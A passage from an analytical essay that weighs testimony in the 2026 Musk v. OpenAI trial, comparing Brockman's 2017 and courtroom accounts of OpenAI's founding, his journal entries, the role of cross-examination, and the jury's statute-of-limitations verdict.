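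Sutskever knows better than anyone why he agreed to join OpenAI. He testified in the trial's third week, but the testimony that made news was about other things. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports the value of his stake and the year he spent collecting evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. His interests conflicted, since he stood to gain from OpenAI's success but had tried to remove its chief executive. His account of who recruited him would therefore be more credible than Musk's or Brockman's.

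Altman testified the same week, while his honesty was being challenged. Fortune (2026) describes evidence from two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, about the board's decision to dismiss him in 2023. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said he did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These doubts about his honesty matter less for the founding than one might expect, because the important evidence from Altman is an e-mail he wrote in 2015. He had a motive to reassure his largest donor that day, but OpenAI named Sutskever research director about an hour later, and Sutskever took the job, so there is no reason to think Altman was bluffing.

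### Musk's part in Brockman's two versions

Brockman gave Musk a much smaller role in court than in 2017, when he credited Musk and Altman together with the "crisp vision" that the other guests heard at the dinner. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, noted that in Brockman's telling Altman was around far more often than Musk. They found the "gee-whiz energy" of his testimony "off the charts". He described the group sitting in traffic for an hour and a half before the launch and not noticing because they were enjoying themselves so much.

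He went further when his own lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him. The Mendocino Voice reports that he said Musk was hard to reach, did not understand AI deeply and was unlikely to make time to learn. He said Musk's harsh remarks about one early project had upset an engineer so badly that the engineer "almost left the field".

Brockman's description of Musk as "hard to reach" does not match the e-mails from the founding, in which Musk repeatedly answered him and Altman within hours. Musk may have become harder to reach later, or Brockman may have meant that he seldom came to the office. Musk also made some technical contribution. Zaremba told Gradient Dissent he thought Musk had suggested Dota because progress in such a complicated game would be undeniable. If Zaremba is right, the project from which OpenAI learned the value of computing power was Musk's idea, regardless of how well Musk understood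 neural networks.

Brockman had an interest in both versions. In 2017 Musk was a major donor to OpenAI and its co-chairman with Altman, and Brockman lost nothing by complimenting him publicly. By 2026 Musk was asking the court to remove Brockman from his post. Both accounts can be factually true, since Musk could have supplied a vision at dinner and then stayed away. But each account emphasized what suited Brockman at the time. Musk's statements call for the same caution, since he runs a competing AI company, xAI, and was seeking tens of billions of dollars in damages.

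Brockman was a witness with a large financial stake in OpenAI. Newsday (2026) reports that he valued it at nearly $30 billion and said he had invested none of his own money. His lawyers tried to show the jury a text message in which Musk, after a failed attempt to discuss a settlement, told Brockman that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, excluded the message.

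### What the oath added

Lying under oath is a crime, which presumably deters some witnesses. Cross-examination is more useful to a historian, because an opposing lawyer can show a witness a document and ask him to explain it. Through cross-examination, the jury learned about Brockman's promised $100,000, and Musk had to reconcile the $100 million he once said he had given with the $38 million he could show.

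Testimony under oath was less useful on the recruiting of Sutskever. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had called Brockman as a witness, so the hostile questions came first, and Brockman told the Sutskever story afterwards, when his own side questioned him. Lopatto (2026) reports that the next day Molo summed up the founding story as one in which Musk hardly figured, and pointed out that Musk's money had been key. Brockman objected to this summary, as he did to every summary Molo offered. They were arguing about how important Musk had been, which an oath does little to settle. Asking to see the messages between Brockman and Sutskever from the week of the launch would have been more useful.

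### The journal

Molo had much more success questioning Brockman about his private journal. In his 2017 blog entry, Brockman wrote that he had found a problem "more important to me than my role". In August of that year he asked himself in the journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He told the court that this was the sum that would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. Molo then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. In other entries he worried that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would mean "a very nasty fight" with Musk, and that Musk would be right to say they had not been honest with him.

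People write things in diaries that they would not defend the next day, and diaries are easy to quote selectively. Lopatto reports that when Molo accused Brockman of inventing an explanation for the trial, OpenAI's lawyer found support for it in the same entry, including the words "real decision is fire Elon". The entries date from two years after the dinner, so they cannot show what Brockman wanted in 2015. But they show that he could think a good deal about money in private while leaving it out of his public writing, so its absence from "My path to OpenAI" is not evidence that he wasn't thinking about it.

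### The verdict

A nine-member jury heard closing arguments in mid-May. It took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the failed claim at $150 billion.

The deadline for bringing a claim normally runs from when the person suing knew, or should have known, that he had grounds to sue. The jurors therefore had to consider what Musk knew in the years after OpenAI began to change its structure. They did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to him, or who had thought of the lab or talked Sutskever into joining it, so OpenAI's win is not evidence for Brockman's account of 2015.
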